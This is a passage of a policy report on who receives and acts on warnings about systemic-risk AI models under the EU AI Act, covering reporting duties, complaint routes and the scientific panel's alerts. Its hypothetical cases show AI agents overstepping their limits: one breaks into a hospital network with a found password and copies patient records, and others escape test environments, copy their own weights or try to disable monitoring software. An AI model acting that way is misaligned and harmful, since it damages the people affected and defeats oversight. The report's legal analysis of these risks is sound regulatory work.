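# Who acts on a warning about systemic risk from AI under the EU AI Act

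## The bodies that share responsibility for systemic-risk models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year. Its preamble gives its purpose as a single set of rules for AI across the internal market, with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. When one of the most capable AI models is found to be dangerous, the European Commission, the Union's executive, is legally responsible for acting. A panel of 60 scientists can warn the Commission, the Commission must inform a board of national representatives, and authorities in the 27 Member States police most of the products that might contain a dangerous model.

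The Commission supervises AI models, and national authorities supervise AI systems with the Commission's support and advice. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), calls this a hybrid model of enforcement. Researchers it cites think national authorities still dominate, which could make enforcement uneven across the Union.

### Models, systems and systemic risk

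Who is responsible depends on whether the danger lies in a model or in a system. The Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describe a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different systems or applications. Marcelin gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system is what a person uses, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and the model is the trained component inside it.

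A provider is the company that develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name. A downstream provider builds an AI system on a model, often one from another company.

The model rules bind a provider, wherever it is based, only once its model reaches the European market. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, the model can be offered on its own or built into one of the provider's products. Article 3's definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, which matters for warnings from a developer's own tests. One duty begins earlier, since providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

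The Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. The term covers only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which is the line of companies from the model's developer to the firms that sell finished products.

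In a statement of 31 July 2026, reported by The Brussels Times, the Commission named the main types of systemic risk: loss of control, the use of AI for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, dangers to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI.

Foreseeable harm is enough for a systemic risk. A "serious incident", the other term that recurs in warnings, requires harm that has already happened. Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

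- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of Union-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If an AI agent escapes from a test environment and engineers stop it before it does damage, the escape may therefore reveal a systemic risk without causing a serious incident in this sense.

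Article 51 of the Act sets out two ways a model can be classed as a systemic-risk model, which brings extra duties. The first way is for technical tools, indicators and benchmarks to show that it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetical steps on numbers with a fractional part) in total. The European Commission must amend this figure when technical progress makes it out of date. The second way is for the Commission to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the scientific panel.

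The law treats systemic-risk models separately from "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk systems, including those that score exams, sort CVs, decide on credit or serve as safety components in critical infrastructure. A system can be high-risk even if the model inside it is small, and a chatbot that runs on a systemic-risk model may not be high-risk.

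### Who the bodies are

**The AI Office** is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Article 3 defines it as a "function" of the Commission and adds that any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission, so it is not an independent agency and its legal decisions are the Commission's. It enforces the model rules and shapes how companies apply them through guidelines and codes of practice. Its Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford.

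**The scientific panel** consists of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They have backgrounds in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the social effects of technology. Under the Commission regulation published on EUR-Lex, they must be independent of every provider of AI systems or models, and they are paid for tasks they carry out at the AI Office's request. The panel advises on which models count as systemic-risk models and how to evaluate them, and it helps national authorities on request. Its most distinctive power is to send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning that a majority of the panel must adopt.

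**The AI Board** has one representative from each Member State, with the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor as observers. Marcelin reports that researchers see its role as limited to advice and coordination, but it is where national governments learn what the Commission is doing about a model.

**Market surveillance authorities** are the national bodies that check AI systems on their country's market. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Some countries and sectors use a specialised authority, for example for AI used by banks or law enforcement. Each Member State also has a notifying authority, which designates the organisations that assess high-risk systems. Those assessments happen before sale, so the notifying authority has little to do with warnings.

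**The European Data Protection Supervisor**, the EU's own data protection regulator, takes the place of a national authority when an EU institution, body or agency uses an AI system.

**The Advisory Forum** has members from academia, civil society and industry, including small companies and start-ups. The Commission appointed the forum and the scientific panel together. According to The Brussels Times, the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do standardisation bodies. The forum gives technical advice on the law as a whole, but it has no equivalent of the panel's power to issue a qualified alert.

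The table shows each body's role when the concern is a general-purpose AI model. The information column covers what Article 90 requires after a qualified alert. It doesn't cover other duties to report incidents, which have their own rules.

| Body | Can warn the Commission about a model | Must receive information after an alert | Can investigate | Can compel a provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (Commission) | Has no need to: it can open a case itself | Yes, the alert goes to it | Yes: models and some systems | Yes, up to fines and withdrawal of a model |
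| Scientific panel | Yes, by qualified alert | No | No, though it may gather information itself | No |
| AI Board | Advice only | Yes: before the Commission uses its powers, and about measures it then takes | No | No |
| Market surveillance authority | Yes, by asking the Commission to use its powers | No, though its government has a seat on the Board | AI systems only | Providers of AI systems only |
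| European Data Protection Supervisor | Yes, in its role as authority for Union institutions | No, though it observes the Board | AI systems that Union institutions use | Only for those systems |
| Advisory Forum | Advice only | No | No | No |
| Downstream providers | Yes, by complaint | No | No | No |
| Whistleblowers and other complainants | Yes, through the Commission's online tools | No | No | No |

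Many people can warn, but only the Commission appears in the last two columns for models. *Article 90* of the AI Act makes the Commission's response to a qualified alert optional. After informing the Board, the Commission "may exercise" its powers to assess the matter.

### The split between the Commission and national authorities

That concentration of power comes from Article 88. Its first paragraph, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 88*, gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which covers general-purpose AI models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national regulator therefore cannot fine a company for breaking the model rules, even with strong evidence. Under the second paragraph, as reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, the regulator can ask the Commission to step in where that is necessary and proportionate to help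 the regulator do its own job.

National authorities still supervise most AI systems. The main exceptions are systems from the same provider as the underlying model and systems inside very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July, moved these to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's own chatbot in most respects, while Portugal's authorities supervise a product that a Portuguese start-up builds on OpenAI's model.

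Unlike the General Data Protection Regulation, the Union's privacy law, the AI Act gave a single enforcer, the Commission, responsibility for AI models from the start. Marcelin describes enforcement of the privacy law as decentralised in principle, with national authorities required to cooperate in cross-border cases under the "one-stop shop". With a single enforcer, a provider cannot look for the most lenient country, and 27 regulators need not agree on whether a model is dangerous. But if the Commission does nothing, nobody else can compel the provider under the Act's rules for AI models.

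### When the rules and powers begin

Since 2 August 2025, model providers have had to document their models, pass certain information to authorities and downstream providers, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 111 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before that date in 2025.

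The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Most of the relevant providers had by then signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025 that they can use to show compliance. If the newly appointed scientific panel had sent an alert in July 2026, the Commission could have discussed it with the provider but could not yet have used its powers under the Act to force an answer.

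National authorities cannot yet hold providers to the high-risk requirements, because the AI Omnibus postponed most rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk systems in regulated products to 2 August 2028. In the meantime, they can enforce the bans on certain practices, most of which date from February 2025, and the transparency rules that took effect in August 2026, such as the duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

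### Three kinds of delay

A warning about a dangerous model can stall because no body is responsible for it, because two bodies disagree about which of them is responsible, or because the responsible body is slow. These cases can look alike from outside, since in each one weeks pass without action.

There may be no working authority to act on a warning, either because the danger falls outside every definition, as with a model that never reaches the Union market, or because the law assigns it to an authority that barely exists. Member States had to designate their authorities and single points of contact by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27. A country missing from the list may still have had an authority, and the count may well have risen since. The legislators nevertheless acknowledged the "delayed establishment" of governance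 at national level in the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These delays matter less for a warning about a model, because the Commission is responsible in every country, but someone who finds the same fault in a local product may have nobody to report it to.

A national authority and the Commission may disagree about which of them should handle a case. Suppose a company in Lyon sells a customer-service agent that runs on another firm's model, and the agent copies client files to an outside server without instructions. If the cause is how the company set up the agent, the case belongs to the French authority. If the model tends to behave this way wherever it is installed, the case belongs to the Commission. The model's provider may hold the evidence that would settle the question, but the French authority cannot use the model rules to compel the provider to hand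 it over. Each authority could reasonably wait for the other. The laws can overlap too. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of the platform X over its Grok tool under the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms. The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's model rules. Since August 2026 a similar case could fall under both laws, but a dispute between authorities would be less likely because the Commission would be in charge under either.

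**The responsible body is slow.** In this scenario, everyone agrees that the Commission is responsible, but it takes months to decide. It may lack staff, doubt the evidence, prefer to talk to the provider first or fear the political consequences of a clash. The AI Office calls compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice", which is sensible when a provider cooperates and the danger is remote. When the danger is moving fast, starting with dialogue could delay action until it is too late to help.

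If no authority is responsible for a warning, it needs to be clearly assigned to one. If two authorities dispute who is responsible, they need a rule for deciding who takes the case or a way to work on it together. If the responsible authority is slow, a deadline or more staff would help more. Giving national authorities power over models as well might help when the Commission is slow, but it would invite disputes that the Commission's exclusive power now prevents. Telling these three problems apart in a real case requires knowing who held the legal power when the warning arrived, whether another body claimed or disclaimed the case, and how long the holder took to use that power.

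## How warnings reach the authorities

When a general-purpose AI model contributes to harm, the AI Act requires only the model's provider to report it to the Commission, and only if the model is a systemic-risk model. All others who warn the Commission about a model do so by choice. They include national authorities, companies that build on the model, people who work for its provider, and the scientific panel through its qualified alert. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to answer any of these warnings.

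### Reports from providers of systemic-risk models

Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider of a systemic-risk model must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible ways to correct them. The provider must report to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days. It also doesn't explain when reporting to a national authority is appropriate, so the provider makes the initial judgement.

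The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a commitment on incident reporting. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the time limit for a first report is 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on severity. The period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The table compares these limits with those of Article 73, which sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems.

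| What happened | Model provider that signed the Code, to the AI Office | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national authority |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate category |
| A person's death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

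After its first report, the provider must update the AI Office every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must cover the timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective action and the root cause. Signatories must also look for incidents they haven't heard about, by following media reports, research papers and incident databases and by giving users and downstream companies a clear way to contact them. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

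A provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, which declined to in July 2025, must report "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. The Commission could still penalise a slow report, but it would have to argue that the delay was undue rather than point to a missed deadline, as it could with a signatory.

Article 55 does not require the AI Office to do anything when it receives a report. The Office does not have to acknowledge the report, assess it within a set time or pass it on.

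### What signatories send before an incident

Signatories must give the AI Office some information about dangerous capabilities before any incident occurs. The main document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which the provider must submit before placing the model on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report covers the model's characteristics and how the provider assessed and mitigated systemic risks. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that companies should make clear who in the firm is responsible for overseeing those risks, at senior management level where appropriate. The AI Office also receives the provider's safety framework, which sets out in general terms how the company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable.

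If tests before release show that a model can help someone attack a power grid, the finding belongs in the Model Report, along with the signatory's reasons for thinking its safeguards are good enough. If the finding comes after release, the signatory must revise the report when it has grounds to believe that those reasons no longer hold. The Code lists near misses and serious incidents among the events that can trigger a revision, but the signatory judges whether one is needed. A signatory that thinks an escape from a test environment was a one-off, and that its safeguards remain adequate, can conclude that the report needs no change.

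A provider must notify the Commission that it is developing a model with systemic risk, even one it keeps for internal use, but it must submit a Model Report only when it releases the model. A laboratory could therefore run a worrying model internally for months without having to tell the AI Office what its tests found.

Signatories must also log relevant information continuously to capture early signs of a serious incident. As act legal explains, these signs are often scattered, and staff may lose or overwrite them before anyone notices the incident. The log stays inside the company until an incident occurs or the Commission asks for it.

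### When an event counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) covers only four kinds of harm, and only once they have happened, so it excludes an escape that engineers stop in time. Article 73 allows for some uncertainty, but only about whether the system caused the harm: a provider must report once it sees a "reasonable likelihood" of a link.

Many of the terms are vague or have no definition in the Act, and companies have complained that this makes it hard to build a reporting procedure, according to DLA Piper (2025). Some cases show where the line probably falls:

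- A model breaks out of its test environment and copies another company's customer files. Data protection is a fundamental right in the Union, so this probably counts.
- An agent switches off the pumps at a waterworks, and staff restart them the same afternoon. The disruption may be serious, but it isn't irreversible. It counts only if somebody fell seriously ill or the stoppage did serious damage.
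- A tester finds that a model gives workable instructions for making a pathogen. This is a test result, with no incident at all, however alarming it is.

The definition also concerns an AI system, while Article 55 concerns models. The mismatch is usually harmless, because a model does damage only when someone runs it inside some software. It matters more for tests, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release from the Act, except for testing in real-world conditions. A provider could argue that an accident in its laboratory is exempt. The AI Office could reply that a test which reached someone else's servers had become real-world testing, or that the model was already on sale in another version.

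For signatories, the Code may close part of this gap. Its category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline, expressly includes a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) outside its developer's control. Article 3(49) has no such category. If the Code adds a fifth kind of harm to the Act's four, a signatory must report that its model has copied itself even if nobody is hurt. If the Code only sets deadlines for incidents that already meet the Act's definition, the signatory must report the breach only when it leads to one of those four harms. The first reading fits the Code's text better, since the self-copying category would otherwise cover almost nothing, though a company with something to lose by reporting might prefer the second.

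Developers often succeed in provoking bad behaviour in tests designed to do so. One argument for the narrow definition is that a duty to report every such result would overwhelm the AI Office and might encourage companies to test less. But a rule could cover only some near misses. For example, it could require companies to report when a model acts against its instructions outside the test environment.

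### Reports about high-risk systems

Article 73 (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is two days for a "widespread infringement", meaning a large-scale breach of consumer or similar protections. To meet the deadline, the provider may first send an incomplete report. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has informed the authorities.

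The Act sets tighter deadlines for the national authority than for the recipient in any other reporting channel. Within seven days, the authority must take appropriate measures, which under the EU's general law on market surveillance can include a recall or a ban on sale. It must notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the incident involves fundamental rights, it must also inform the national bodies that protect them.

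Providers of AI systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, need to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations if they already have equivalent reporting duties under other Union law. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices.

The AI Omnibus changed who receives reports about systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a high-risk product that a company builds on its own model. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers of these systems report to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is located. If an American company has its representative in Ireland and the harm happens in Finland, the Irish authority receives the information, but the new text doesn't require the AI Office to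 tell the Finnish authority.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that every provision of the Act that was neither already in force nor postponed began to apply on that date. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the duty falls on providers of "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, a provider can answer that no system is legally high-risk. A national authority that tried to fine a company for failing to report would probably lose, because it would have to rely on a classification that doesn't yet apply.

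For older products, the gap will continue after that date. The amended Article 111 applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new rules begin. A recruitment program sold in 2026 and never significantly redesigned could stay outside Article 73 indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

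The practical guidance was also late. Article 73 required the Commission to publish it by 2 August 2025, but a draft didn't appear until that September. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* says that the draft also deals with overlapping duties under other Union laws. The European Commission (2025) stated in the draft that the guidance doesn't cover the separate duty of model providers under Article 55. Providers of high-risk systems can already download a reporting form, published with the draft, from the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template serious AI incidents*, and they can report voluntarily.

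The delay in applying the high-risk rules also affects warnings about models. Reports under Article 73 would give the Commission evidence about a faulty model from companies other than its developer. If three firms in three countries reported similar failures in products built on one model, the Commission would have reason to examine that model. Until the rules apply, the Commission relies more on the developer's own reports.

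### Complaints from companies that build on a model

A downstream provider can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) if it thinks a model's provider has broken the rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission published *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* on 31 July 2026. The company fills in and signs a form in any official EU language, explaining why it qualifies as a downstream provider and why it is complaining, and emails it to the AI Office. The AI Office issues a reference number and will tell the company if the complaint falls outside the Office's remit. The Commission says it will examine the information but gives no date for a decision.

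A company can't make such a complaint anonymously. Citing the privacy statement, PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps personal data for 10 years after closing a file. The model provider can see the file when it exercises its rights of defence. A start-up whose only product runs on the model would be accusing a supplier that it can't easily replace. PPC Land expects this to affect how often companies use the channel, and the channel seems unlikely to be where news of a dangerous model first appears.

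### Requests from national authorities

Under Article 88(2), a market surveillance authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model. The Act prescribes no form for the request and sets no deadline for a reply.

The AI Omnibus introduced a stricter procedure for requests about the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The authority making the request must name the provider or deployer, describe the facts, identify the rule it thinks the company has broken and give well-founded reasons. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it must either say that it intends to act or explain why it does not. If it acts, it must report major developments and the outcome.

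If a French authority suspects that a chatbot breaks the rules, and the same company makes the chatbot and its underlying model, the authority can expect an answer about the chatbot within four months, but the Commission has no deadline for answering a request about the model. The authority may therefore do better to present its concern as one about the chatbot, even when the model is the more likely cause. Requests about AI systems must also go through the country's single point of contact, so a country that has been slow to name one may struggle to send them.

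### Complaints from the public and reports from insiders

Anyone who thinks somebody has broken the AI Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85*. For systems that the AI Office supervises, people can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* instead. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that consumers, companies and public interest organisations can use the tool without a professional link to the provider. They must give their names, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description. With the complainant's consent, the AI Office may refer the complaint to a national authority.

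The complaints tool excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers. A member of the public can therefore use it to complain about a chatbot but not about the model behind it.

Anyone professionally connected to a model provider, or to the provider of a system that the AI Office supervises, can also send a report through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can stay anonymous, attach documents, and use a secure inbox to answer follow-up questions and check the progress of their report. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) dates the launch to the end of November 2025, eight months before the channel for downstream providers, and lists contractors, shareholders and board members among the tool's users.

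Legal protection for users of the whistleblower tool began only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. An engineer who reported something in spring 2026 had encryption but no safeguard under the Act against dismissal. Even now, European protection may do little for an engineer in San Francisco whose employer has no reason to fear a European court. The tool is still the only formal channel through which the AI Office can learn of a near miss, or of a bad test result on an unreleased model, against the developer's wishes. But a report must concern a possible violation of the Act, and it isn't obvious that there was one if the developer had no duty to report the incident or result.

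None of these routes is open to an independent researcher. Suppose a university group discovers that a model on the market tries to disable monitoring software. The group doesn't build a product on the model and has no professional tie to its provider, and the public tool doesn't accept complaints about models. The group can tell the provider, publish a paper that a signatory should notice, or try to interest a national authority or a member of the scientific panel. It can also write to the AI Office, which can open a case on its own initiative, but no procedure applies to such a letter.

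### Cyber incidents under NIS2

If an AI agent breaks into a computer network, the NIS2 Directive of 2022 also applies. It sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health, mostly those of medium size or larger. Article 23 requires them to report significant incidents to the national computer security incident response team, or to another authority that the country has chosen. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The response team should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and advice.

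NIS2 puts the duty to report on the victim of an intrusion, while Article 55 of the AI Act puts it on the developer of the model. NIS2 also sets a lower threshold for harm than the AI Act. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused severe disruption or "is capable of causing" it, so a hospital may have to report an AI agent's attack on its network even if it stopped the attack in time. The directive also defines near misses and lets organisations report them voluntarily.

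### An AI agent enters a hospital's network

In a hypothetical case, a Dutch start-up with 12 employees sells a purchasing agent that runs on a systemic-risk model from an American company that has signed the Code. A medical wholesaler asks the agent to estimate what hospitals will order next month. The agent finds a password in a public code repository, uses it to log in to a large Belgian hospital's systems, copies patient records to an outside server and crashes the scheduling system for the operating theatres. The hospital postpones surgery for a day, but no patient is seriously harmed.

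| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Due in this case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | National response team, or the NIS2 authority | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report a month later | Yes |
| Hospital | Data protection authority | 72 hours after learning of the breach | Yes |
| Hospital | Affected patients | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high | Yes, since these are health records |
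| Model provider | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 5 days after learning of its model's involvement | Yes |
| Start-up | Belgian market surveillance authority | 15 days | No |
| Wholesaler | Start-up, then the market surveillance authority | Immediately | No |

The duties to the data protection authority and to patients come from the General Data Protection Regulation. The duties in the last two rows would apply only once the high-risk rules begin, and only if the agent were a high-risk system, which a purchasing tool normally isn't. A firm of 12 people would usually be too small for NIS2. The company with the agent's logs therefore has no duty under the AI Act or NIS2 to report to anyone.

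If the crash had permanently destroyed systems the hospital needed to operate, the model provider would have two days to report instead of five. If the provider hadn't signed the Code, it would have to report without undue delay, because copying the patient records probably breaches obligations that protect fundamental rights.

These deadlines start at different times. Suppose the hospital notices the intrusion at nine on Monday morning. It must warn the response team by nine on Tuesday, and give a fuller account to both the response team and the data protection authority by nine on Thursday. By then the hospital may know only that somebody logged in with a stolen password. Investigators might take three weeks to trace the login to the start-up, and the start-up might need another week to work out that its agent was responsible and tell the American company. The American company then has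 five days to report to the AI Office. The AI Office could therefore hear about the agent more than a month after the break-in without anyone missing a deadline.

### Whether the recipients must share what they learn

The AI Act requires the authorities that enforce it to share some information with each other. National authorities must notify the Commission of Article 73 incidents, and the AI Office must pass on reports about the high-risk systems it supervises. But when a model provider reports an incident under Article 55, the AI Office has no matching duty to inform national authorities. The provider tells them directly only if it thinks that is appropriate.

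The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act protect trade secrets but leave authorities free to exchange information and circulate warnings (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter IX*).

The connection between the AI Act and NIS2 is weaker. The directive requires response teams to inform other affected countries and ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, where appropriate. It also requires Member States to ensure, as far as possible, cooperation with bodies such as data protection authorities. It predates the AI Act and doesn't mention the AI Office. In the hospital case, the Belgian response team would have the technical traces of the intrusion, while the AI Office would have the model provider's explanation. The response team could call the AI Office if it suspected that an AI agent was involved, but neither law obliges it to.

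## The scientific panel's qualified alert

The scientific panel's qualified alert is the only warning about a model that the Commission can receive with a deadline for the AI Office's response. Article 90 of the AI Act creates the alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs how the panel works, gives the AI Office two weeks to process it. But the AI Office can restart the two weeks by asking for more information, and the regulation does not expressly require it to explain a decision to take no action.

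### The two grounds for an alert

The panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as a systemic-risk model. No harm needs to have occurred, so a model's escape from a test environment can justify an alert even if engineers stop it in time.

Article 90 doesn't define "concrete", "identifiable" or "Union level", but the panel should probably be able to name the model, describe how it could cause harm and explain why the harm wouldn't stay within one country. An AI agent's attack on one Belgian hospital would meet this standard if the underlying model tends to behave the same way wherever companies install it. Test results showing that a model gave workable instructions for making a pathogen would probably meet it too. An essay arguing that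 future models may escape human control would not be enough.

The panel's power to issue an alert about an unreleased model is less clear. A provider could argue that the panel has no such power because the Act excludes research models. The panel could answer that providers' duty to notify the Commission during development would make little sense if the rules on systemic-risk models applied only from release.

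The second ground is useful when a powerful model has not been classified. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the amount at which the law presumes high-impact capabilities, and the model still matches the best ones on difficult tests. The Commission can classify it under the criteria in *Annex XIII* (Mishcon de Reya), which include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation. But the Commission may not know that the model exists, or the provider may have failed to notify the Commission. *Recital 113* (Mishcon de Reya), a numbered explanation in the Act's preamble, presents the qualified alert as a way for the AI Office to learn of such models.

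These provisions are carelessly drafted in places. Article 52 lets the European Commission designate a model as a systemic-risk model after an alert under point (a) of Article 90(1), which covers concrete risk, although point (b) is the ground that covers classification. This looks like a mistake, but it probably does little damage because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. Article 90 also requires every alert to give the contact point of the provider of the model "with systemic risk", as if the Commission had already classified it. A provider that relied on those words to challenge an alert under point (b) would probably lose, because its reading would leave that ground with almost no use.

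### What an alert must contain

Article 90 requires an alert to give reasons and to contain at least the provider's contact point, a description of the relevant facts, and any other information the panel considers relevant. The panel doesn't have to estimate how likely the harm is, identify a rule the provider has broken, or recommend a response. It can include information it has gathered on its own initiative, so an alert can rest on published research or members' own experiments.

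Article 7 of the implementing regulation lets panel members start work on an alert without permission from the AI Office. But under Article 9 the Commission pays members only when they act as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. The rapporteur leads the task, normally with two contributors. Members who work on an alert without such a request are therefore unpaid, apart from expenses for travel and, in some cases, accommodation and meals.

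Without this rule, members could assign themselves paid work, so the Commission would lose control of part of its budget and the panel might have a financial reason to look for trouble. But the rule also discourages the most valuable kind of alert, one about a danger that the AI Office hasn't noticed and so hasn't asked anyone to study. Most members work in academia, so they have limited time for unpaid investigation. The AI Office could reduce this problem without a change in the law by formally requesting the work when members bring it a credible concern, which would allow the Commission to pay them.

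Members can also gather evidence at a public hearing. If at least three of them ask, the chair may request that the panel's secretariat organise a hearing with outside parties, and the regulation allows hearings that prepare an alert. The university researchers who find that a model disables monitoring software have no formal channel of their own, but they could present their results there. The Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions, so a hearing would be a poor choice if the panel didn't want the provider to know about its suspicions yet.

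### Obtaining information from the provider

A model's provider often holds the strongest evidence about it, such as records of what an agent did, the results of unpublished tests, or internal messages about a fault. The panel can't compel the provider to share this evidence. It has to persuade the Commission to request the information from the provider under Article 91 of the Act.

Under the implementing regulation, only a rapporteur may apply for the Commission to request information. At least a third of the panel, 20 of its 60 members, must authorise the application. The rapporteur must show that the task can't go ahead without the information and that they are asking for no more than the task requires. The AI Office then has two weeks to assess the application, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to send the request. If it refuses,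 it must give the panel its reasons.

The requirement for a rapporteur could block an application before any member votes on it. Article 7 gives the Commission the power to appoint rapporteurs, in consultation with the chair, but Articles 15 and 19 give it to the secretariat, and the preamble gives it to the chair and the secretariat together. The difference is smaller than it seems, because the AI Office runs the secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. On a literal reading, members who begin an alert on their own initiative have no rapporteur unless the Commission appoints one, and without one even a unanimous panel can't make a valid application.

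Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* allows a more generous reading. It describes the panel's two grounds for an alert and then calls for a way to obtain information from providers so that the panel can perform "those tasks". On this reading, the Commission should appoint a rapporteur when members preparing an alert ask for one. This fits the law's purpose better, but it depends on the preamble, and recitals help courts interpret a law's articles without creating duties of their own.

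The restrictions on access protect documents that could show competitors how a provider built its model or help attackers get past its safeguards. Naming a rapporteur makes one person accountable for the documents and lets the Commission check for conflicts of interest before anyone opens them. The AI Office can also refuse access if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

Under Article 17, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see what the provider sends, and only for a limited time. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of the members voting for it would not have read the provider's documents. The rapporteur could perhaps circulate a summary without the confidential details, though the regulation has no provision for one. Adding such a provision would be a small change to the rules and would let the other members judge the evidence for themselves.

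Members can influence what the Commission asks a provider without using this procedure. In autumn 2026 they contributed questions to the AI Office's own requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). This route is faster and needs neither a rapporteur nor 20 supporters, but it works only when the AI Office already wants to question the provider.

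### The vote

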